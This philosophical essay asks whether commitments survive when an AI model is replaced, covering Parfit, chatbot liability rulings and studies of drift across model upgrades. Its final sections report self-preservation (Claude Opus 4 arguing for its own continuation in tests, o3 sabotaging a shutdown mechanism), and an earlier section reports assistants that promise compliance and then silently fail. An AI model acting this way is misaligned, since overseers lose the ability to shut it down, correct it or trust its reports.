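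Hume's penalty for breaking a promise, the loss of future trust, also requires a promisor that lasts. Once a model no longer runs, there is nothing left to distrust, but roasters can still refuse to trust the café chain, or an agent that keeps its name when its model changes. This is a good reason to treat the chain or the agent as the promisor.

Parfit's remark about convention therefore seems right, and it applies more widely than he took it to. A practice can settle what happens when the promisor changes, just as a club's rules can settle whether a re-formed club is the old one. But the practice's rules are not necessarily fair, because Rawls's argument applies to those who have used the practice, and the new model hasn't yet used it.

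### The unity that action requires

Christine Korsgaard replied to Parfit in her 1989 article "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency". She accepts that there may be no deep fact that unites a person, but argues that we have to regard ourselves as united in order to act. A person has one body and can't walk in two directions at once, so they must settle any conflict among their motives. Most things worth doing also take time, so a person who starts one has to think of whoever will finish it as themselves. Steuwer groups her reply with a related argument by David Brink, who thinks that treating each stage of a life as a separate agent would give us far too many overlapping agents.

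The purchasing agent has one budget and one order book, though no body, so it can't order 1,000 kilograms from Rosa for March and also give the whole March order to her rival. Agreeing to a five-year deal also makes sense only if whatever places the order in year four will treat the deal as its own. If we follow Korsgaard, the natural promisor is whatever has to act as a unit over those five years, such as the agent with its files or the café chain, and a model version that the developer will replace within months is a poor candidate. Korsgaard observes that a group that needs to act as a unit has to form itself into a sort of person, such as a corporation.

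Korsgaard also thinks the source of a change matters. Someone who becomes very different through her own choices and reflection can remain the author of her life, but a change imposed from outside threatens this. The old model had no part in the decision to replace it, so if it was the promisor, Korsgaard's view makes the change more serious than Hume's or Scanlon's does. If the chain was the promisor, it made the change itself and can't escape the commitment that way, just as a firm can't escape a commitment by reorganising its purchasing.

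As Steuwer explains, Mark Johnston replies to Parfit that the justification of practices such as morality doesn't depend on any metaphysical view of persons. If Johnston is right, weak connections between two versions could not by themselves cancel a promise. Steuwer thinks metaphysics could matter, but argues that Parfit confuses wanting connections to last with losing a bond when they don't. Parents want their children to be happy and successful, but their special concern doesn't end if the children turn out otherwise. In the same way, Rosa might hope that her buyer won't change much without thinking that it owes her less if it does. Steuwer rests the bond on continuity instead, but this helps less with models, because a developer that replaces all the weights at once may break that continuity.

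### Whose promise it was

It matters a great deal whether a promise belongs to the company or to the model, but some of a model's statements aren't promises at all. "I expect we'll order more next year" is a forecast, and the new model doesn't wrong Rosa if it orders the same amount as before. Others sound like promises but are more sensibly read as forecasts of the model's own behaviour. "I'll always check the invoice twice" describes how one set of weights tends to behave, and it may be false of the next. The successor needn't keep it, but the chain should correct it if suppliers have stopped checking their own invoices because of it.

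Courts have mostly dealt with statements that a company makes through a chatbot. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

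Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for the whole site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

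The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, although people often describe the case as one in which an airline had to keep its chatbot's promise. Negligent misrepresentation requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The difference from a promise would matter to Rosa. Moffatt might have lost if Air Canada had tested its chatbot with great care and it had still made the mistake, whereas a promise binds even a careful promisor. The damages were also meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. That came to the difference between the two fares, which is also what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot had been right. Rosa's two sums would differ. She could claim the $63,000 she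 has yet to recover on the machine if the chain had misled her, but $126,000 if it had broken its promise, assuming she can sell the beans elsewhere at $9.

Moffatt's claim didn't depend on which model ran the chatbot. If Air Canada had replaced the model the next morning, it would still have owed the money, because it was responsible for the website Moffatt relied on. *Moffatt* doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that an English court would take a similar approach to such a dispute.

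In a judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm went further than the Canadian tribunal in explaining why a chatbot's words count as the company's own. In April 2025 the chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website said that its two directors, the television doctors Rick and Nick, were specialists in plastic surgery. They weren't, and the website had never said they were. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that nobody could tell why it gave these answers. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it, since it had easily stopped the answers with one new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The court also relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, which had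 treated documents generated by contract-writing software as the act of the company behind it.

The Hamm case also shows why fixing a model may not be enough. The company repaired its chatbot soon after the complaint but refused to sign an undertaking not to make the claims again. The court ordered it not to repeat them and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The order applies to the company, so it will still apply if the company installs a different model. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal.

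In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that AI-written summaries in a search engine are the operator's own content, not mere search results (LG München I, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), American courts had apparently not decided a similar case by June 2026, but a 2025 California law bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

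A Chinese court reached a seemingly opposite result. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, though City News Service reports that he asked for only 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI can't make legally binding expressions of intent, and that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. Neither side appealed, as the lawyer Ivy Liang notes, so the ruling is final.

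The Hangzhou and Canadian rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Air Canada deployed its chatbot to tell customers about its fares, and the chatbot did that badly. Nobody deployed the Chinese chatbot to offer compensation. If Rosa's buyer had promised her a share in the café chain, the chain could fairly say that giving out shares isn't a coffee buyer's job. It can't say this about an agreement to buy coffee. The Hangzhou court also held that an AI can't act as an agent or representative, but this needn't help the chain, which can make an agreement through software that isn't its legal representative.

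Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a statement a chatbot had no authority to make may fail to change a contract but still support a claim from a customer who reasonably relied on it. Companies often disown such statements quickly. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the bot had invented the rule, and a co-founder wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy. Customers welcomed the quick correction because the invented rule was worse for them than the real one. If the bot had invented a discount, some of them would have wanted to hold Cursor to it.

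In our example, the price and quantity are the chain's promise. The chain has agreed to buy Rosa's beans, so the new model should place the April order with her, just as a new purchasing manager should. Parfit's argument doesn't apply, because the promisor hasn't changed.

### How a successor could become bound

It is harder to say whose promise the three months' warning was. Suppose the chain has told its suppliers that only signed contracts bind it. The warning isn't in the contract, so if it is anyone's promise, it is the old model's.

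It isn't obvious that a model can make a promise. The Hangzhou ruling doesn't settle this, because legal and moral capacity can differ. An eight-year-old can't sign a lease, but she can promise to be home by six and be in the wrong if she isn't. A model that understands what Rosa wants to be assured of, writes to assure her of it, and can do what it says has at least some of what promising requires. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the model is a moral agent, a question that also arises for blame. If it is enough, and the promisor is the agent with its files, then replacing the model changes only part of the promisor, and the agent is still bound unless its weaker connections to its earlier self release it. If the promisor is the old model, the new one starts free of the promise but could become bound in other ways.

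The simplest way for a new version to become bound by an old version's promise is to accept it. If Rosa writes to the new model about the three months' warning the old one promised her, and it replies that it will keep to that, it has made a promise of its own. Its obligation then no longer depends on its relation to the old model. In the same way, a person can take on a dead friend's promise to look after a dog.

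Acceptance needn't be explicit. Suppose the new model reads about the warning in its files, says nothing, and keeps using Rosa's monthly estimates, which she sends only because she trusts that she will hear about any cut in time. After half a year, it has given her reason to expect the warning from it too, though a single order would probably not be enough. If the old model recorded one month's notice by mistake instead of three, and the new model tells Rosa that it will honour what its predecessor agreed, it has accepted three months, because both of them would take its words to refer to the actual agreement.

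The weakness of this route is that the successor can decline, so Rosa's protection would depend on the new model's goodwill or on whether its developer has trained it to regard earlier versions' promises as its own. Such training would make acceptance more reliable, but it would be odd to call the result the model's free choice. It might be better to say that the developer has made a policy, and to hold the developer to it.

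A successor might also become bound by taking over a role. A new head teacher should normally honour her predecessor's promise that the school will stage a play in June, because the job comes with the promises he made as head. She needn't honour his promise to play golf with the caretaker. The promise of three months' warning seems to come with the role, because it is about orders and the old model made it while doing the purchasing. A promise to write Rosa a poem every Christmas would not come with the role.

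Roles deal well with a problem that worries Palmer. He imagines a friend who asks him to look after her belongings while she steps into a teletransporter. The machine damages her slightly and makes a perfect copy of her elsewhere, and both ask for the belongings back. On Parfit's view, Palmer seems to owe more to the copy, which is more like the friend he made the promise to. Promisors can branch too. If the chain replaced the old model with three, one buying coffee, one milk and one furniture, all three might be equally connected to the old model, but only the one that buys coffee would owe Rosa the promised warning, because it has taken over that part of the job.

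The comparison with taking over a role works better than Parfit's comparison with parents. Children don't choose their parents' commitments and usually have lives of their own, whereas a successor model is brought in to do its predecessor's work. But someone in a role usually owes duties to more than one party. The new head teacher answers to the school as well as to the pupils. If the school cancels all plays, her personal duty to stage one lapses, though the school may still owe the pupils an explanation. Similarly, if the café chain orders its new model to stop giving warnings, the model isn't obviously wrong to obey, and Rosa's complaint is then against the chain. So taking over a role looks more like performing an organisation's promises than inheriting a model's own.

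Finally, a successor might be bound because it keeps the benefits. Palmer imagines a rich investor who saves a struggling artist from suicide and makes his career, asking only that the artist promise to help if the investor ever needs it. Years later, the artist is famous and the investor is living on the street. Palmer thinks it would be morally repugnant for the artist to refuse to help, although both men have changed so much that Parfit's view might release him from the promise. Refusing would be repugnant partly because the artist still has the career he received in return for his promise.

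The café chain also saved $36,000, because Rosa charged $2 less than the going rate on 18,000 kilograms in return for a commitment that the new model now proposes to drop. Even someone who thought the new model inherited no commitments could object to it dropping Rosa while the chain keeps the money.

But this argument supports a smaller obligation than the promise did. It requires only returning the $36,000, which would leave Rosa far short of the $126,000 she loses if the chain buys elsewhere. In Palmer's example, the benefit was a whole career, so it's hard to tell whether the artist owes help because he kept the benefit or because he promised. If the artist had lost everything too, many of us would still expect him to share a sandwich.

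Robert Nozick questioned obligations of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, he argued, you don't owe them a day just because you enjoyed listening from your window. A successor model is in a similar position, since nobody asked whether it wanted what its predecessor gained. It also holds very little of that gain, because the money is in the chain's account and the new model keeps at most a set of files and a responsive supplier. Nozick's objection doesn't excuse the chain, which chose to accept the discount.

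Suppose the new model concludes that none of this binds it to give Rosa three months' warning, but knows from its files that she is counting on one. She may be hiring a second roaster because she expects it. The new model can tell her in one email that it won't keep to the arrangement, so that she can plan accordingly. Letting her go on believing that a warning will come would be a separate wrong, whoever made the original promise.

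## Whether a version's record predicts its successor's conduct

Suppose the café chain's new model writes to Rosa that it will honour everything its predecessor agreed. She then has a commitment, but whether she should hire a second roaster because of it depends on how likely the new model is to keep it. A model can owe her something without being likely to deliver it, just as an unreliable borrower still owes the money he borrowed. And a buyer who owes Rosa nothing might still give every supplier plenty of notice out of habit.

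The old model placed 18 monthly orders on time. How well that record predicts the next 42 orders depends on what produced it. If the chain's accounts department pays Rosa's invoices, prompt payment will probably continue, because that department hasn't changed. But if a manager pressed the old model to skip an order in a slow month and it refused, the refusal came at least partly from its weights, which the chain has now replaced.

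A resemblance between two versions has to have the right cause to justify blame, but its cause doesn't matter for trust, because a rival company's model that behaved exactly like the old version would be just as good a buyer. Two versions' shared history is useful to Rosa only as a reason to expect them to behave alike when nobody has checked.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developer, and trust in competence from trust in alignment. Trust in alignment is roughly the belief that the assistant's or developer's aims fit those of the people it serves. So Rosa could reasonably keep trusting the café chain, and even the new model's arithmetic, while suspending judgement about whether the model will keep its word when that costs money.

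### The same files on a different model

An operator who replaces an agent's model usually gives the new model the old instructions and memory files and expects the agent to carry on as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They treat an agent as a model, an external state that the operator controls, and a protocol covering the task instructions and prompt format. They changed the model and kept the other two identical. They say the agent has drifted if its behaviour changes more than it does when the same model starts a fresh session.

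The tasks came from PACT, a benchmark that gives a model a job in a regulated business, a set of rules, and a decision with several options, only some of which comply. Kang and colleagues used 96 items from 12 domains. Some items put the model under pressure from a deadline or a manager, and others included an argument that the rule didn't apply. The external state was a description of a "compliance-aware" assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable, plus three invented memories, such as declining a manager's request to skip a verification step.

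Each run began with a question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then had to make the decision and respond to someone who challenged it. A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, rated the opening statement from 1 (no commitment to the rules) to 5 (absolute commitment) and judged whether the final choice complied.

The researchers used three models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu. They ran each model with the external state, with the same state in a fresh session, without the persona and memories, and with an added note about the change of model. They ran every item five times in each arrangement, for a total of 5,760 runs.

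In every run, all three models professed strong commitment, scoring 4 or 5. What they did under pressure varied more:

| Model | Complied with persona and memories | Complied without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | 93.3% |
| GLM | 93.8% | 94.0% |

Suppose a bank's agent makes 10,000 decisions a month in which, as in the test, someone wants a rule bent and argues when the agent refuses. If the benchmark rates held, the agent would break the rules about 290 times a month on Gemma and about 620 times if the bank moved it to GLM with the same files. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 6.2 percentage points, so the move could add as few as 70 violations a month or as many as 620. Moving the agent from GLM to Gemma would more than halve its violations, so drift can also be an improvement.

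Kang and colleagues found statistically significant drift in two of the three possible swaps. The 3.3-point gap between Gemma and GLM is the more convincing. Gemma and DeepSeek differed by 2.5 points, but the interval for that difference starts at 0.1, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several differences at once. GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, which the researchers count as preserved identity. But the interval for that difference reaches 3.5 points, so the true gap could be as large as the one between Gemma and GLM.

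The persona and memories raised compliance only for Gemma, by 5.8 points, which moved it from the least compliant of the three models to the most compliant. An operator who ran this agent on Gemma would have good evidence that the files worked, but that evidence would be misleading about GLM, where they made no measurable difference. This is a problem for the view that an agent with its files is what persists when the model changes, because how much the same files shaped the agent's conduct depended on the model.

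The added note said that the model's "backend infrastructure" had recently changed but its identity and values had not, and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. Compliance changed by +1.5 points for GLM, −1.4 for Gemma and −0.6 for DeepSeek, none of which was distinguishable from zero. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a new model has never observed the old one's behaviour and so has little to compare its own with.

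These swaps were between model families, as when an operator changes supplier, not between successive versions of one line. Successive versions from one developer might be closer to each other than Gemma is to GLM. The test was also multiple-choice and used one fixed set of memories that the researchers wrote, whereas a real agent gathers its own.

Other tests suggest that models can differ far more. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that compliance differed by as much as 46 percentage points among twelve models under identical conditions. When the researchers added a deadline and left out any firm instruction to comply, all twelve complied 9% of the time or less. An agent with no recorded violations may therefore simply not have faced such conditions.

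### What a model professes

The opening question in the compliance experiment did little to distinguish the models, because they all gave nearly the same answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question, such as one about the details of a policy, might separate models better, but operators and customers are likely to ask a general question like the opening one.

Models can break their promises much more often than these did, which was in 3% to 6% of runs. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes 2,031 sessions with eight models, in which assistants systematically promised to follow instructions about how to carry out a task and then failed to without saying so. A log of what the assistant does, which the paper recommends for regulated work, would expose these failures.

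Models' descriptions of their own character are no better at predicting their conduct. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample from 80 models. They compared each model's behaviour with its self-description on a standard personality questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For people, the figure is around 0.30. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise found that models' stable accounts of their own traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks.

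*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out another problem with asking a model whether it has changed, which is that the same parameters whose change is in question also produce the answer. The new model's email to Rosa may well create an obligation, but it is very weak evidence that the model will meet it. An email declining to promise her three months' warning would be much better evidence of how the model will act, because models rarely decline to make promises.

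A model's manner is also a poor guide. Zhao and colleagues identified a trait they call "responsible", but it measures the use of words such as "we", "please" and "thanks", not reliability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored among the highest on it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 among the lowest. Newer models generally scored lower, and models that scored higher tended to succeed at fewer tasks. A customer who finds the new version curt has therefore learned very little about whether it will do the job.

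### Which memories survive an upgrade

A successor can act on its predecessor's dealings only if it receives the records in a usable form. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, built 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about its facts, changes and contradictions. They stored each history in several formats and had two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, each read memories it had written and memories the other had written.

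With structured records, which put each fact in a fixed slot such as project, deadline or date, changing which model wrote the notes moved accuracy by about a tenth of a point at most. The writer mattered more with free-form notes. Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly from its own notes but only 33.9% from Llama's, while Llama answered 37.6% correctly from its own notes and 47.5% from Qwen's.

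The explanation seems to be that Qwen took better notes. In a preliminary check, its notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% in slightly more space. In Goyal and Ray's limited test, rewriting old notes in the new model's style recovered nothing, because the old notes didn't contain the missing facts.

A model can sometimes repair damaged notes using the original history. With the full history, Qwen rebuilt notes that were at least 90% as useful as fresh ones in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never reached that mark, because it ran out of room to write. Without the history, no repair reached 90%. An operator who deletes old conversations to save space may be deleting the only complete record of what its agent agreed to.

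Some agents search their memory for relevant passages instead of reading all of it, using a separate model that turns text into numbers. Goyal and Ray upgraded that search model too. Rebuilding the whole index improved accuracy by 11.9 points, but an index that was half old and half new improved it by only 5.0. With a mixed index, the agent finds the wrong passages more often, and the system reports no error.

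If the chain's old model entered "notice before cutting an order: three months" in a slot for notice periods, its successor would almost certainly find it, but if it summarised months of correspondence as "good relationship, flexible on volume", the promise of notice is probably lost. The experiment covers one pair of small models and scripted histories, and its structured format suited the test because the researchers designed it around the kinds of facts in those histories. A real file has to hold agreements that nobody foresaw when they designed the slots.

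### Successive versions of one line

People have asked whether a new version behaves like the old one since soon after ChatGPT's release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and, as Kaplan recounts, reported large changes on several tasks. Those models have since been retired, but more recent measurements point to similar changes between versions.

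Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a question that an old version answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu counted negative flips in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, the new version missed between 25% and 29% of those its predecessor had answered correctly.

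From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, average accuracy on these questions rose by only 2.1 points, but the new version lost 365 of the old one's 1,245 correct answers and gained about 430 others. Many of the lost answers were probably close to guesses, since the losses were concentrated where the old model had been least confident. On a set of school maths problems, the same update lost only 2.6% of the correct answers. These are small models that answered the multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, and the results are about knowledge, not conduct, but they show how much can change while the average stays nearly the same.

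*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the better comparisons of conduct between versions. A model played a user with conspiratorial or manic ideas in 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two research assistants graded every reply. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o flattered the user, escalated the drama, reinforced delusions or gave harmful advice about three times as much as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. But the two models suggested outside help at similar rates.

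After the Wan lawsuit, OpenAI said that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. The comparison supports the general claim that a newer version behaved better. It gives less support to the specific claim about urgent situations, though none of the conversations concerned medication and OpenAI has released newer models since. In Anthropic's simulations of the Mythos 5 breach, Mythos 5.1 was also safer than Mythos 5, but far from safe. In both cases, a prediction based on the old version's record would have been too pessimistic, but the new version still needed watching.

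Smaller changes can also matter to a business. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several Claude versions on programming tasks. Code for database queries and logins stayed stable, but structured data often came back in a different form, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. A purchasing system that expects orders in one format could reject a sensible order in another.

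A model's behaviour can also change without a new version name, so users may not know that anything is different. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour through one developer connection reversed between August and October 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. The August results came from an earlier benchmark whose method they adapted, so differences in procedure could explain part of the reversal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a clearer case. One component of a model's bias halved over seven weeks under an unchanged identifier, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The paper could not identify the cause and found no notice from the provider.

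### What to carry over and what to test again

A user can reasonably keep relying on whatever the new model doesn't control, such as Rosa's contract, the chain's payment habits and any structured records. She can also keep a rough opinion of the product's general ability, because the new versions that Sheng and Lu tested usually scored higher than the old ones and never scored more than a point lower on the multiple-choice questions. If the developer has warned customers about past changes and admitted past faults, she can give that some weight too, because the people who did so probably still work there.

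Users shouldn't assume that a new version will answer particular questions as the old one did. A pharmacist who checked last year that a chatbot gave the right interactions for ten drugs needs to repeat the check with the new version, however much its average accuracy has improved. Conduct under pressure and anything that depends on the model's own notes also need fresh tests.

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for running such systems safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and on a fresh set. It suggests measuring drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering it or passing it to a human. Suppose that two versions each break a rule in 30 of 1,000 test cases, but never in the same ones. Their conduct differs in 60 cases, or 6%, which a tester would miss by comparing only their violation rates.

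To interpret that 6%, the tester needs to know how often the old model's answers differ between runs. Kaplan therefore begins by comparing two samples from the same model, which should differ only by noise. His experiments also show that the test settings matter. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so they should test a new version both with and without it. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately in small models, so an ordinary update may not cause it.

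Tests of this sort are practical for an operator but not for most customers. A tester needs a little over 600 decisions from each model to have a four-in-five chance of telling a violation rate of 2.9% from one of 6.2% at the usual significance level. Rosa sees one order a month, so she would need more than fifty years with each model. Her 18 punctual orders from the old model are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

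Rosa has no record of the old model giving three months' warning, because it never cut an order. Its punctuality is little evidence of whether it would have. The chain could test the successor in an afternoon by giving it Rosa's file and a simulated instruction from a manager to drop her at once, running this several hundred times, and counting how often it sends the warning. Rosa can ask for that count before she hires anyone.

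## Promises made to a model that is later replaced

People and companies can also make promises to a model. Suppose the café chain's old model spots a mistake in Rosa's accounts that would have cost her $2,000. In thanks, she promises the model that she will give $500 next spring to a charity of its choice. The chain replaces the model in January, before the model has chosen one. The chain has no obvious claim to the $500, because Rosa promised it in return for the model's help, not for anything the chain did. Should she let the new model choose the charity, choose it herself, or keep the money?

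Whether a model can be owed anything is as doubtful as whether it can deserve blame. But at least one large developer has made public commitments about its retired models, and several writers want developers to pay models for help. The value of such promises depends on what happens when the developer replaces the model.

### An asymmetry between the two sides

Parfit doubted that people can bind their later selves by promising on their behalf, but he thought a promise could cover the later selves of the person who receives it. We can ask people to promise "I shall help you, and all your later selves". No later change in the recipient's character can plausibly weaken such a promise, because people can bind themselves to help anyone they like. A man can promise his sister that he will help her son through college, and nobody thinks the promise is void because the son is a different person from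 her.

In that example, the sister received the promise and the son benefits from it. He can turn down his uncle's money, but only she can release his uncle from the promise. If a later self is like the son, it can benefit from a promise it can't cancel. Parfit accepts this. He writes that if you change faster than I do, I may regard myself as committed to your earlier self and think that you can't release me. He compares this to a promise to help the children of someone who has since died, which nobody can release us from.

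If a developer promises version 4 of its model that it will help "you and all your successors", version 5 should get the help, but it doesn't follow that version 5 may renegotiate the promise. A developer that wants later versions to have that power needs to give it to them explicitly.

### The young Russian

Parfit's main example is a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self.

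In middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

Ordinarily the husband could release his wife from the promise, because she made it to him. There are exceptions for people who aren't thinking clearly. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may refuse him when he begs, because addiction clouds his judgement, without thinking that he has become someone else. But Parfit asks us to suppose that nothing clouds the husband's judgement. The wife can then think herself still bound only if the man releasing her is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made the promise. She may believe that the young man she married has gone, and that she would betray him by doing what her husband now asks. On this view, nobody can release her, because the only self who could do so ceased to exist when he lost his ideals.

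The example is persuasive partly because many readers like the young man's cause. Suppose instead that a greedy young heir makes his wife promise never to let him give land away, and that at fifty he becomes generous. Few of us would want her to keep the promise. Parfit could say that she still has an obligation to the young man, but that the good done by giving the land away outweighs it. That answer seems reasonable, and it matters for AI because a replaced model may have had worse values than its successor.

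### Beck's objections

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of promising for the sake of argument but objects that Parfit's example of the young Russian doesn't fit it. On that view, one self can't bind a later one, yet the young man arranges for his later self to lose an inheritance. Beck argues that he was entitled to sign away only the land that his present self would inherit, and that his present self would never have asked for it back.

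Parfit might reply that the wife makes the only promise, and it binds only her. The document disposes of property, much as a father might leave his farm to a church, depriving his son of it without promising anything on the son's behalf. But the father owns his farm, while the young Russian hasn't inherited anything yet. If his later self really is like another person, Beck seems right that the young man is giving away something that will belong to someone else.

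Beck also points out that the wife changes. He assumes that about twenty years have passed, and Parfit says he remembers little of his own life twenty years earlier. If the wife is now a new self too, the young woman's promise no longer binds her. If she has changed only partly, she is still partly bound. But then the husband, who has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects, should still have part of the power to release her. Beck says nobody knows whether his remaining power cancels out her remaining obligation.

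If her promise retains 60% of its strength and he retains 40% of his power to cancel it, subtracting one from the other leaves 20% of the promise's original strength. If his release instead removes 40% of the remaining strength, 36% is left. Parfit's view doesn't determine which calculation is right, or whether a partial power to release someone is any power at all.

Beck's last objection is that marriage also rests on a promise. If the husband's change is like a death, the woman is his widow and not the wife whose consent the document requires. This seems to take Parfit's view further than necessary, because a court can look up who is married to whom without asking about their ideals.

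The objection about the wife's own change is much weaker when a company makes the promise, because a company can remain bound after all the staff who made it have left. The objection about the inheritance may apply more strongly to models than to people, since an old model may want a say in what its successors are like.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use, record any preferences the model has about future models, and store the record with the weights. The company explicitly did not commit to acting on those preferences.

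Anthropic made its promises partly for safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred to object by ethical means, but misbehaved when the test left it no ethical options. Anthropic also mentioned users who are attached to particular models, researchers who want to study old ones, and, "most speculatively", the possibility that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It can't keep every model in service because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

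It isn't clear that Anthropic made these promises to any model. A zoo can promise its visitors that it will never sell an elderly elephant without promising the elephant anything. If Anthropic made its promises to the public, no later Claude can release Anthropic from them, because Anthropic never owed them to Claude. This changes if Anthropic repeats a promise to a model, perhaps in its retirement interview, and the model cooperates because of it.

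Anthropic has acted on at least some of what models told it. It piloted its retirement interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a trial support page.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. After an interview, the model also agreed to write essays for a newsletter. Anthropic called Opus 3 a "natural first candidate" for an exception because of its popularity, and made no similar commitment for future models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the November 2025 commitments as preliminary steps.

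Anthropic had promised only to keep the weights and conduct the interview, so continued access for Opus 3 was a favour. Opus 4 can't claim the same treatment just because Opus 3 received it. Anthropic also says on its list of current and retired models that it hopes to make past models publicly available again, which is closer to a forecast than a promise.

### Whether the weights are what the model cares about

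Arbel and colleagues raise a problem for Anthropic's policy of preserving model weights. A promise to preserve something can persuade a model to accept shutdown only if the thing preserved shares the model's goals. If those goals belong to a single long-running conversation or to a group of agents working together, storing the weights may not help, because it would not by itself preserve that conversation or group.

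They also distinguish goals that are satisfied whoever achieves them from goals the agent wants to achieve itself. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. A model that wants users to get good help may be content with a capable successor, but one that wants to give the help itself may not be content even with a copy.

Some evidence suggests that having a surviving copy matters to some models. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. A guarantee that the weights will survive might reassure models like these.

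Opus 4's behaviour in Anthropic's tests suggests that it may also have cared about its successor's values, since it objected more strongly to a replacement whose values differed from its own. A stored copy would do little about that. Some influence over the next model might help, but Anthropic has offered only to write down the old model's wishes. Beck's objection gives the company a reason to stop there, because if a successor is like another person, its predecessor has no obvious right to decide what it will value.

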